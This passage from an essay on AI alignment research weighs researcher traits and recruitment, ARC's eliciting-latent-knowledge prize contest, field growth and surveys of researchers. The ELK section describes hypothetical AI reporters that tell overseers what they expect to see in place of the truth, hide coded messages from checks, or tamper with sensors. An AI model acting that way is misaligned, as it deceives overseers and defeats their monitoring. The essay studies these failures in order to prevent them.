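Dai's history doesn't fit the stricter half well. Dai began to worry about AI takeover as a first-year computer science student, after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and Yudkowsky later convinced Dai of how hard it would be to make AI friendly. Although Dai had needed persuading that there was a problem, Dai spotted a lethal difficulty in Yudkowsky's early plan, which was for a small team to build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. Dai thought it implausible that such a team could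 win a race against the rest of the world, which was spending far less effort on safety, and by 2004 was arguing for a pause in AI development.

Dai's other early ideas include b-money, a 1998 design for a digital currency that preceded Bitcoin, and updateless decision theory, an account of how a rational agent should choose. Others ignored several of these ideas for years before rediscovering or popularising them. Dai doesn't attribute this record to exceptional intelligence. Dai scored 1440 on the SAT, the American college admissions test, which was in the 99th percentile and equivalent to an IQ of about 135, though Dai suspects the true figure is higher. Cryptography seemed to Dai to be full of much cleverer people. As an intern, Dai struggled for three months with an algorithm for factoring large numbers, then met another intern who had mastered it in the same time and was presenting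 an improvement to it.

The essay's explanation for Dai's success in picking promising problems is fairly high ability and wide knowledge, without the things that usually distort people's judgment, rather than the unexplained gift Dai first suspected. One distortion is overconfidence, which makes people latch on to their first good-looking idea. Working in cryptography corrects this quickly, because flaws in a scheme are often very hard to find but also hard to deny once somebody points them out. People who don't want to be humiliated learn to attack their own proposals first. The other distortion is pressure from a job. Dai made enough money selling software to retire before turning 30, and could then work on subjects that no university or company was asking for.

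Dai thinks these advantages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that high ability, self-scepticism and independence each multiply the value of someone's work by ten. A person who has two of them and gains the third goes from 100 to 1,000, while a person who has none and gains one goes from 1 to 10. Money for training would then do the most good if it went to people who already had most of these traits, rather than to teaching everybody a little self-scepticism.

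It isn't clear how much of this is about character. One commenter on the essay suggests instead that Dai moved between fields often and brought to each one concepts that its specialists lacked. Updateless decision theory fits this well. It began as an attempt to solve a puzzle about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence, and Dai made progress by looking for the answer in decision theory instead of probability theory. If this explanation is right, Dai supplied cognitive diversity and would have been less original among people with the same background.

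Self-scepticism didn't always help, either, because it can lead someone to reject a good idea that contradicts a bad consensus. An early version of the theory implied that an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The conventional view was that a rational player betrays, so Dai added complications to make the theory match, and dropped them only after Yudkowsky hinted that cooperating could be rational.

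### Eleven million very intelligent people

Dai thinks people can't overcome these distortions even with a large advantage in IQ, so enhancing intelligence may not be enough by itself. Dai has this doubt despite having been an early supporter of stopping AI development and making people smarter.

In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Dai argues that intelligence seems to have surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act in time. If Dai's own IQ is 145, about 11 million people are more intelligent, and almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to do anything about AI risk. Ten years ago one could say they had never thought about AI, but Dai no longer finds that explanation plausible. People with enhanced intelligence might therefore create hard strategic problems faster than they solved them.

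The figure of 11 million comes from a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, on which 0.135% of people score above 145. Another commenter objected that test-makers set that average in rich, healthy countries. With a worldwide average of 90, the number falls to about a million, because a small shift in the average greatly changes how many people score at the extremes. Dai then had AI models redo the estimate by region and got 7.5 million, or six to seven million with slightly lower assumed scores for China. The commenter had already warned against trusting national figures, since some come from selective testing in a few big cities.

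Dai's argument hardly depends on which number is right, because the field employs a tiny share of even one million people. But intelligence could still strongly affect who joins the field. Suppose there are 2,000 alignment researchers and 500 of them have IQs above 145. Then one in 22,000 of Dai's 11 million very intelligent people would work on alignment, compared with about one in five million of everyone else, a ratio of more than 200. If there are only a million very intelligent people, the ratio would be more than ten times larger. Schooling and wealth would explain some of the difference. Dai's observation is good evidence that high intelligence isn't enough to make someone work on AI risk, but it is much weaker evidence about whether more intelligence would help.

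In the comments under Dai's essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that a higher IQ can largely make up for a lack of other traits. For example, a therapist with an IQ of 155 who is only somewhat attuned to clients might do as well as a very attuned one with an IQ of 130, because the first thinks of more explanations and drops the wrong ones sooner. He adds that a population with many more very intelligent people will also contain more who combine intelligence with whatever else is needed, even if enhancement doesn't improve the other traits.

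The second argument's arithmetic is right, but whether it favours enhancement depends on how much intelligence alignment needs. Suppose one person in a thousand has the other traits, regardless of IQ. If an IQ of 145 is enough, between 1,000 and 11,000 people already have the full combination, and finding them would be far easier than creating more. If alignment needs an IQ of 175, the bell curve used for the 11 million figure implies only about 2,400 such people on Earth, two or three of them with the other traits, though bell curves are unreliable that far out. The shortage of people looks like a reason for enhancement only in the second case.

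Benson-Tilsen would like to enhance wisdom too, and agrees that it is harder. He thinks extra research effort would be better spent on measuring personality traits than on measuring IQ, though he reports a worry that oppressive governments might use personality measurement to select for obedience. A commenter on his essay points out that there is no wisdom test to use as a target. Such a test would be unnecessary if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that judgment comes with enough intelligence.

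### Physicists, or people who can stay confused

Wentworth thinks some people already have the intelligence required. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he estimates that making any headway on the core problems takes roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate. He complains that the field recruits mostly through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and that these clubs attract fairly typical science undergraduates. He says these students can't see where to start on the hardest part of the problem, so they turn to something easier, while physicists who understand that part tend to see ways to approach it.

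The degree itself doesn't matter to Wentworth, who has only an undergraduate one. But he has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study, and he doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning gives people comparable general skill. In the comments he explained that he chose physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, and only partly for their intelligence. He thinks people usually find a way into a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and borrowing tools that worked there. Motivated people could in principle learn most of this from textbooks.

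The commenter who disagreed doubts that alignment is hard in the way that physics exams are. The commenter thinks researchers need strong independent judgment, creativity and the ability to connect small details to a large picture, but above all a willingness to remain confused. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up many times, including in the week before he succeeded. People who last that long without results are often obsessed, because nothing else would keep them going despite the financial and social pressure to do something normal. The commenter would advise against putting physics postdocs from good universities in a room and hoping for progress.

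*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a good alignment researcher needs to understand what values are, but should be uncertain about this today because philosophers have no satisfactory account of it. If so, funders who prefer confident applicants with a clear plan are partly selecting against good judgment.

Another participant in the thread liked the idea of the patient obsessive and distrusted it for that reason. The examples are all successes, and plenty of other people may be obsessed for decades with the wrong thing without historians of science writing about them. The same participant hadn't seen promising work from anyone of this type who wasn't also visibly quite intelligent, and recommended that people who take this path treat it as a gamble that will probably fail. The picture of solitary genius is also doubtful, since, as someone else in the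 thread pointed out, Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters and Darwin at least 7,591.

### Whom would each of them recruit?

| What good researchers have | Whom to recruit | Can others learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to notice lethal problems unprompted (Yudkowsky) | People who have found serious flaws without being asked | Yudkowsky doesn't know how to teach it |
| Self-scepticism and independence (Dai) | Able people from fields that quickly punish overconfidence, with income that doesn't depend on an institution | Perhaps, but Dai thinks a few years of cryptography is too much to ask |
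| A physicist's ability and mathematical tools (Wentworth) | Physicists and others with equally broad technical knowledge | Yes, over years |
| Tolerance of confusion, creativity and obsession (the commenter) | People who seek out the problem themselves and can go years without results | The commenter has no method to recommend |

Wentworth and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about physicists, since physics is full of people with legible achievements. But Yudkowsky writes in the closing points of *AGI Ruin* that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress. String theorists work for decades with hardly any experimental feedback, so perhaps they are the physicists he would want. A recruiter who followed Wentworth would value their mathematics, and one who followed the commenter would value their patience. If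 a string theorist they hired did well, neither recruiter could tell which trait had mattered.

These writers are partly describing themselves. Yudkowsky says the field needs people who notice the danger on their own, as he did. Dai credits a career in cryptography followed by early retirement, which was Dai's own path. Wentworth recommends broad technical study. He has no doctorate, but someone once remarked that the subjects he had studied looked like a recommendation to assemble your own. Each may be right about what helped them, but each is generalising from a single case, and none can say how many people with the same traits made no progress. Dai does at least consider luck as an explanation.

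Alignment researchers can't settle this the usual way, by seeing who does the best work, because they don't agree on what good work is. Recruiters therefore tend to select for whichever trait they already favour. Wentworth thinks the people at ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, showed what real progress looks like. One of its organisers was flattered but called blanket dismissals of mainstream alignment research silly. Yudkowsky would prefer to promise large payments for good work once it is done, so that funders don't have to guess who has the missing ability. But somebody would still have to recognise the good work, which he says the field can't do, and few people without savings could afford to work for years in the hope of a prize.

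Training hasn't settled the question either. According to *Upgrading the AI safety community*, the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught people to reason better, supplied recruits to MIRI for years and believed it was teaching what a person needed to help save the world. Yet Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he didn't know how to pass the ability on. Another commenter points out that nobody has tried a programme as long as an ordinary degree, which is a fair objection to giving up on training.

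Alignment researchers already use an exercise that could also serve as a rough test of candidates. One person proposes an alignment scheme, another tries to break it, and both then ask what other schemes the same flaw would break. A recruiter could give a hundred candidates the same ten schemes, with flaws that experts already know, and compare the results of physicists, cryptographers and people chosen only for their high IQ scores. This would show who finds known flaws quickly. Candidates would more rarely find a flaw that the experts had missed, and the recruiter would need help to tell a new flaw from a candidate's mistake.

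## Have capable newcomers to alignment repeated known failures?

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's nonprofit, ran a public version of the exercise in which one person proposes an alignment scheme and another tries to break it. ARC offered prizes for progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI to tell people what it knows, and received 197 proposals. The results are the most direct evidence for the sceptics' claim that newcomers mostly rediscover ideas with known flaws, but they support only a milder version of it.

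### A diamond and a camera

In a thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in video from a camera and predicts what the camera will show next. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond on its pedestal. People watching the video see nothing wrong. The predictor's internal numbers may encode the fact that the diamond is gone, but in a form that nobody can read.

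ARC wanted a way to train a second part, the reporter, to read those numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can only train it on questions they can answer themselves, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. A *direct translator* answers using the information in the predictor's numbers. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video fools the person, so the training examples can't distinguish them. If simulating a person takes less computation than translating the predictor's numbers, training may well produce the simulator.

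*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) announcement of the contest, asked for a training strategy that would work even in the worst case. For each proposal, ARC looked for a *counterexample*, a possible situation in which the strategy would still produce a reporter that gives false answers. The announcement listed the known counterexamples and offered $5,000 for any strategy that worked in all of them. A strategy that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if finding a counterexample to it required a new idea.

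About 90% of the entries fell into families that ARC described afterwards. These were the main ones:

| Strategy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | The reporter uses the predictor's state as a random number and picks any world that fits the video |
| Penalise a reporter that others could adapt to predict people's beliefs | The reporter contains a scrambled human simulator that nobody can adapt |
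| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | The reporter passes the second AI coded messages |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | A small change in the state can mean a large change in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |
| Penalise the reporter for reading many parts of the predictor's state | Working out what people will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
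| Compress the predictor's state so that it no longer reveals what people will believe | The best way to compress it may be to simulate a person |
| Use the reporter to alter one fact inside the predictor, then check that the consequences make sense | The reporter detects the alteration and describes what a person would expect to follow |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor may add a new way of predicting, which is harder to translate than a person is to simulate |
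| Let the predictor hand work to a model of human reasoning, so that honest descriptions pay off | The predictor invents a situation that tricks the model into doing useful calculations |

Some of these proposals went through several rounds of objection and reply. Entrants who wanted to reward helpful answers saw that a reporter could hide messages in its choice of words, so they proposed removing its control over wording and checking its answers against one another. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide messages in its claims about facts that can't be checked against anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC thought this objection required a substantial extra assumption about how badly things could go, and it gave those entries prizes.

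### What the results show

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC wrote that most submissions, at a high level, explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. ARC had said when it announced the contest that the space of possible strategies was large and that it had explored only a small fraction of it. If the entries had been spread evenly over that space, most would have been new to ARC.

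But a strategy had to get past every counterexample on the list to win a prize, so the 32 winners, about one entry in six, had not simply repeated published mistakes, even if their ideas were familiar. ARC also reported that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, and that the number and quality of entries had surprised it. The fact that nobody won the $50,000 prize supports the sceptics more than the overlap does.

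The counterexamples are also weaker evidence than failed experiments. They describe worlds in which a strategy would fail, and ARC said that such worlds may not occur in practice. It was unsure whether a reporter could carry out the trick in its counterexample to compression with a realistic amount of computation. One commenter thought the worst-case rule was a mistake because it excluded the most promising solutions. An engineer who needed something that usually worked might develop several of the rejected ideas further.

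The entrants also weren't all newcomers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the first 30 proposals, which came from 25 people, and lists Jacob Hilton as a winner both alone and with Holly Mandel. According to *What just happened?*, a history of the field by a former OpenAI researcher, Hilton was already working at OpenAI for alignment reasons. ARC would also have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 if he hadn't sat on its board. The contest therefore tested both insiders and newcomers, and ARC didn't publish separate results for the two groups.

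The judges could have missed some novelty, since they read nearly 200 proposals in a few weeks and sorted them into families. One entrant complained that ARC had dismissed a proposal with a counterexample that didn't apply to it. An ARC researcher replied that ARC had classed it under a different family, then admitted misremembering it and offered a new objection. The entrant may still have been wrong, but the people who judged most approaches familiar had also written the original list of approaches, and they could easily have misclassified a new idea that resembled an old one.

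### Shared blind spot or obvious first steps?

The ELK entries may overlap with known ideas because newcomers to a problem tend to start with the same few ideas, which doesn't tell us whether they would find a much better one later. Entrants had until mid-February, and if each proposal took a week of full-time work, the whole contest amounted to less than four years of one person's time. ARC's own small team had spent about nine months on the problem by then, so it would be strange if it hadn't already thought of most of the ideas people have in their first week.

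The rules probably also pushed entrants towards similar ideas. They had all read the same long report, which included ARC's own strategies. ARC then told them in the announcement that better training data probably wouldn't solve the problem, and that it was most interested in methods that added a penalty based on the reporter's internal structure. Most of the families in the table do roughly that. A mathematician who would have approached the problem differently had good reason not to submit that idea.

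So the contest doesn't show whether entrants shared a blind spot or were working through the ideas in a natural order. A second contest might, if organisers gave half the entrants only the story of the diamond and the other half ARC's full report, and let some people in each group work for a year. If ideas varied more among people who hadn't read the report, reading it was narrowing them. If ideas varied more only after a year, the early overlap was mostly due to people starting with the obvious steps. If neither happened, it would look much more likely that nearly everyone shares a blind spot or that the problem has very few possible approaches.

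### What happened to ELK afterwards

Shortly after the contest, the ARC researcher Mark Xu put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. He thought the team had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle. ARC expected to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard.

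Christiano's research then moved towards "heuristic arguments", which are meant to explain a neural network's behaviour mathematically but less strictly than a proof. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a sceptical survey of the field, doubts that this will work, because nearly all progress in modern AI has come from experiments and crude tricks, seldom from sophisticated theory. ELK was still Wentworth's main example of a hard alignment problem in December 2024. It had then gone nearly three years without an accepted solution, though only a handful of people worked on the worst-case version for most of that time.

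The earlier AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019 and rewarded good work on alignment in general, attracted less interest. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and produced 17 winners. The organisers blamed the decline partly on the prize's lack of prestige and on how much of their own time it took. ELK attracted twice as many entries in a few weeks as those four rounds combined, with more money and a much more precise question. Prizes can evidently get people to start on alignment, but neither contest was designed to keep them working on it for years.

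Recruiting for intelligence has also been tried on a small scale. Around 2022, an organiser in France tried to recruit International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and held a symposium for them on corrigibility. The organiser concluded that selecting for intelligence alone doesn't work. The people who later did well in the field were motivated, had good judgment, had read the standard essays and were willing to share their work online. But the recruits were very young, and a colleague pointed out that the group had never tried to recruit PhD students. Most of the clever recruits also seem to have left the field rather than stayed and failed. And if having read the standard essays predicts success, the field may be rewarding people for resembling its existing members.

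### How large is the field?

By 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and similar work, up from about 100. These figures add up estimated staff at organisations known for safety work, so they miss many academics. A member of one listed university group said its true number was nearly twice the estimate. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed from staffing at the AI companies that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

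Publications have grown much faster. In 2019, safety papers made up 0.3% of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. In 2026 they made up 8.3% at ICLR and ICML, with NeurIPS still to come. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the exact percentages depend on what it counted as safety, but the growth is far too large to be explained by that.

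In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Woods and Ace find hope in this kind of growth because one of the new researchers might be a year away from the crucial insight. A commenter replied that a field's progress doesn't closely follow its headcount. The new papers are spread unevenly across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019, 657 are on *interpretability*, the study of what a neural network is computing internally. Only 27 are on *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of what a rational agent is and how its goals could stay fixed. Some pessimists consider agent foundations the core of the problem. Conference figures exaggerate the gap because theorists often post their work on forums instead. Even so, the 2025 staff estimates show about eight people at organisations devoted to agent foundations, plus four theorists at ARC.

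MIRI used to be the largest group of that kind. It closed its technical research programme in 2024 and turned to advocacy, and its leaders now think people at present levels of intelligence shouldn't attempt technical alignment. Their view deserves some weight, because they had worked on the problem longer than anybody else and had no obvious reason to belittle their own work. But it may only show that MIRI's approach was bad. Another critic calls agent foundations a castle in the clouds, because it sometimes assumed an AI with infinite computing power, and thinks alignment research became serious only when people began experimenting on real systems.

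### Wentworth's explanation

Wentworth thinks the field has failed because it retains people who produce visible results, whether or not those results matter, and that how hard people work has little to do with it. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on *debate*, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work matters.

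This can leave a hard problem with almost no researchers even if nobody prefers easy ones. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 60% of those still on hard problems give up, compared with 10% of those on easy ones. After three years, about three people are left on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. Anyone who joins then will see more than nine in ten researchers doing what Bob does, and their choice will look like the considered judgment of experts.

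Wentworth thinks AI companies add to this. In his account, an executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly hears from one adviser that alignment is incompatible with racing, and from another that the two might be compatible. The company adopts the second view, usually in a version that favors racing even more than the adviser intended.

Wentworth also describes a habit he calls flinching. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the cameras and other sensors that people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve ELK without trusting the sensors, can't see how to start, and returns to something easier within seconds. She may justify this afterwards by saying that the easier version is a useful step or that future AI systems will do the rest, but Wentworth thinks she usually doesn't look for a justification, because her friends already treat her work as useful.

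The selection story convincingly explains what researchers choose to work on, but it can't show that they choose badly. Wentworth admits this when he says the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. He assumes in the essay that they are mostly the wrong ones and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Flinching is harder to test. Wentworth says that someone argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another, so he would expect the same objections from a researcher who was flinching as from one who was right.

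MIRI is an awkward case for him. In 2015 Soares said its research was guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, which is nearly the opposite of streetlighting. If flinching were the main obstacle, MIRI should have made the most progress, since it flinched least.

### The critics' replies

One reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because a problem on which nobody can make progress is a poor use of a career. The researcher Leo Gao gave an example of how work on an easy problem can lead to progress on a hard one. Many linguists dismissed early neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that avoided the real problem of understanding language. The criticism was partly accurate, yet those networks led to systems that use language very well. GPT-2, an early language model from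 OpenAI, was also unpopular with many academics at the time. Gao's example shows that easy work can lead to progress on harder problems, but not that it always does.

Other critics dispute the facts behind Wentworth's claim that the field is weak because it recruits through student clubs. A respondent with figures from MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and about half were already working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants, behind sources such as personal recommendations and posts on X. These figures are strong evidence against his account of who enters the field, but they don't cover what people choose to work on once they are in it.

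Gao also pointed out that most work in every field is poor. Gao estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a conference like NeurIPS contribute nothing towards human-level AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that in alignment even the most popular work is poor. Gao replied that this had long been true of AI too, and that the paper showing how predictably language models improve with size went almost unnoticed when it appeared.

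Another commenter worried about the opposite mistake of persisting for years with an irrelevant hard problem or a doomed approach. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be wrong about at least some of it, and a field that praised people for never avoiding hard problems could keep them on the wrong one for a decade. The commenter said decision theory took up too much of the field's early effort.

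Researchers may also repeat strategic mistakes. *What just happened?* describes how alignment researchers at several companies justified speeding up AI by warning of an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that would make progress dangerously sudden once somebody used it. Different people applied the argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness, each assuming that something else would limit the pace later. The essay attributes this to the attraction of money, prestige and important-looking work. If that is right, cleverer researchers with the same employers might have produced better versions of the same argument.

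### How much does the lack of a solution prove?

The field is small and most of its work is recent. Growth of 21% a year best fits the estimates of the number of technical researchers. If the number grew at that rate and reached 620 in 2025, they had done about 3,600 person-years of work by then, roughly half of it after the ELK prize. ATLAS, a large experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory, has about 3,000 scientific authors, who do a similar amount of work in just over a year. Fermat's Last Theorem was within human ability, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

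How much we should learn from 3,600 person-years without a solution depends on how long we expected one to take. Suppose we thought it equally likely that people at present levels of intelligence can never solve alignment and that they can solve it in an average of 50,000 person-years. If they can solve it, the chance of having no solution by now is e^(−3,600/50,000), or about 93%, so the failure raises the probability that they never can only from 50% to 52%. If we had instead expected a solution to take an average of 1,000 person-years, the same failure would raise that probability to 97%. So the field's record is good evidence that alignment isn't easy for the people who have tried, but it barely supports the claim that they can never solve it.

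Wentworth's diagnosis weakens the argument for smarter humans, because the more streetlighting there has been, the weaker the field's failure is as evidence of what people can do when they aren't streetlighting. If nine-tenths of the work has gone into problems that don't matter, only about 360 person-years have gone into the ones that do. Even against the optimistic alternative of 1,000 person-years, the failure then raises the probability of impossibility only to 59%.

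The calculation assumes that everyone would recognise a solution. Yudkowsky could reply that mathematicians can check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while nobody can check a theory of how to align a superintelligence. That is a serious point, but it rests on his argument about judgment, and the number of failures adds no support to it.

Researchers haven't solved alignment, but they have made a good deal of progress on it in the plain sense of getting AI systems to do what their users intend. Workers hired by OpenAI preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. *What just happened?* argues that this kind of training made ChatGPT possible and brought many billions of dollars into AI, so it may also have brought the first critical try closer.

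More recent work is closer to the problem ELK was meant to capture. Papers on scheming and deception, on monitoring AI systems and on testing them for dangerous abilities were almost absent from the big conferences at the start of the decade but were regular subjects by 2026. This work gives developers more ways to find failures in their current systems. It also weakens the claim that newcomers only repeat old ideas, since many of these methods require models that didn't exist when the old ideas failed. Researchers still disagree about whether the methods will work on a system that understands them better than its developers do, which is the same disagreement as the older one about rehearsal.

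Wentworth dismisses most of this work as useless for aligning a much smarter AI, except perhaps as political persuasion. But when Gao pressed him about interpretability, he agreed that it was different. He still thought 90% of it was poor, but he would call it plausibly on track to handle the core problems of alignment if there were about ten times as much time as the world seems to have.

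## How alike are alignment researchers, and what came of recruiting different ones?

Alignment researchers are more likely to share a blind spot if they resemble one another. The most detailed evidence comes from *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which describes about 125 researchers who answered a questionnaire from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. Most were under 30, and 84% were men. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, while only four called themselves conservative.

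### What the survey measured

AE Studio found nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where many alignment researchers publish, and gave $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. About 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. They answered standard questions about personality, moral values and attitudes to risk. They then rated statements about alignment twice, first giving their own opinion and later guessing what the community thought.

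The alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap on neuroticism. They gave little moral weight to tradition and a lot to compassion, but differed widely on how much weight to give individual liberty. Fewer than 15% were strongly inclined to take risks. Berg and colleagues suggest that the caution that draws people to AI safety may also discourage them from doing bold research, though they didn't measure how bold anyone's research was.

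Most respondents doubted that alignment research was on course to solve the problem before human-level AI arrives. They also doubted that existing research agendas covered the plausible approaches well, and more than 55% wanted the field to involve more disciplines. Yet they were most enthusiastic about interpretability and testing AI systems, two of the field's most popular topics, and least enthusiastic about theory. Wentworth would probably call this streetlighting, but we would also expect these answers from people who think these topics are the best available and still not enough.

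Respondents guessed well which research their colleagues favoured, but misjudged some of their other opinions. When asked which single quality makes a person most effective, they overestimated how much the community values high intelligence by about 2.5 times, and underestimated how much it values hard work and collaboration. They also overestimated how pessimistic their colleagues were about making progress. If researchers overestimate how much their colleagues disagree with them, they may never raise some doubts that many of them share. The misunderstanding may have lasted, since CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, from July 2026, mentions that people have very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands.

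Everyone who saw the survey post already read the same website, so the sample probably makes the field look more uniform than it is. The general-population scores came from an earlier paper that validated the personality questions, and the people in it may have differed from the researchers in age and education as well as profession. Berg and colleagues report that women were more likely than men to want a multidisciplinary field and slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of control, but that comparison includes only about a dozen women because the sample had nine men for every woman.

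Berg and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they looked at a great many relationships. For example, they found a correlation of 0.19, with a p-value of 0.03, between how steeply people discount future rewards and how much they support theoretical work. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong in about three of every hundred unrelated pairs. Even if this one is real, discounting explains less than 4% of the variation in support for theory. The doubts about whether the field is on course don't depend on this kind of test. But AE Studio has a stake in those doubts, because it works on what it calls neglected approaches and reads the results as a reason to pursue more of them.

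Personality and politics, like age and nationality, are only loosely related to cognitive diversity. Berg and colleagues did find that an algorithm did better than chance at predicting researchers' opinions about alignment from their personality and moral scores. So a field with different personalities might well hold different opinions, but those opinions wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

### Who works with whom

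Studies of publications have mostly looked at the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination by automated systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field or the other. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest co-author chains connecting the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors and has little to do with the divide. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields.

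Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how they dealt with the other field, and it labelled 95.4% of them "disengaged". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper could get that label simply for not mentioning them. Someone writing about a new way to read a neural network's internal numbers has no particular reason to bring up those tensions.

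Neither study measures how alike alignment researchers are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that a divide between safety and ethics researchers could even protect variety, because separate communities can follow independent lines of inquiry. Ethics researchers may not share safety researchers' blind spots, but safety researchers benefit from that only if somebody reads both literatures.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey of 93 researchers in safety and ethics, gives more direct evidence of a methodological preference. The technical researchers tended to place less value on research with human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments, and collaborated less across disciplines. In interviews with 17 of the respondents, though, many technically minded researchers criticised the habit of reducing a complicated harm to a single score.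 People who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in human research than their colleagues, so this criticism may be less common than the interviews suggest.

### How mistakes could spread

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces how the field's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues observed close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, with some risk of a monoculture. Someone can read an assumption in the introductory material, hear it again from a mentor, and then need to hold it to impress a funder. That person may think three sources have confirmed the assumption, when all three got it from the same few essays.

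Funding can have a similar effect. Suppose five funders each have a 60% chance of rejecting an unusual but good proposal. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject it is about 8%. If they all rely on the same adviser, it is 60%. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which it also supports. Transformer also reports that a tight circle of similar donors pays for much of the field's training. Many of the people involved live in the same few cities and are friends, housemates or partners.

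Employers also influence what people work on. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Researchers had little reason to start a project if they expected it to cause trouble. This would bias published research towards reassuring results. A community worried about AI might be biased the other way. Transformer quotes a paper warning that researchers who already fear rogue AI may over-interpret signs of scheming, much as confirmation bias misled scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. The paper adds that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the studies it criticises.

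Transformer's best example of a downside is interpretability, where language-processing researchers complain that newcomers from the safety community ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. Reinventing a method that works clearly wastes effort, but it is less serious than sharing a false belief. Research fashions also change. Google DeepMind, for example, has pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

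### What a common background is good for

Every mature field has required reading, which gives its members shared concepts. In alignment, these let researchers criticise a new proposal within hours of it being posted on a forum, without first arguing over what "deception" means. Familiarity also saves time in hiring. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that people he already knew were much easier to judge. This is an advantage for researchers who expect to run out of time, but it also leads them to hire their friends.

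Some researchers think the alignment field has too few people to pursue many approaches. Five researchers should probably all work on the kind of AI most likely to be built, whereas a million should certainly try other things too, and the field is much closer in size to five.

Alignment researchers also disagree a lot. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether researchers can learn enough from experiments on weak systems, and theorists and experimenters often consider each other's work useless. But people who disagree about an answer can still frame the question the same way. Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept that there will be a first critical try, and researchers who reject foom may still be influenced by having started with it.

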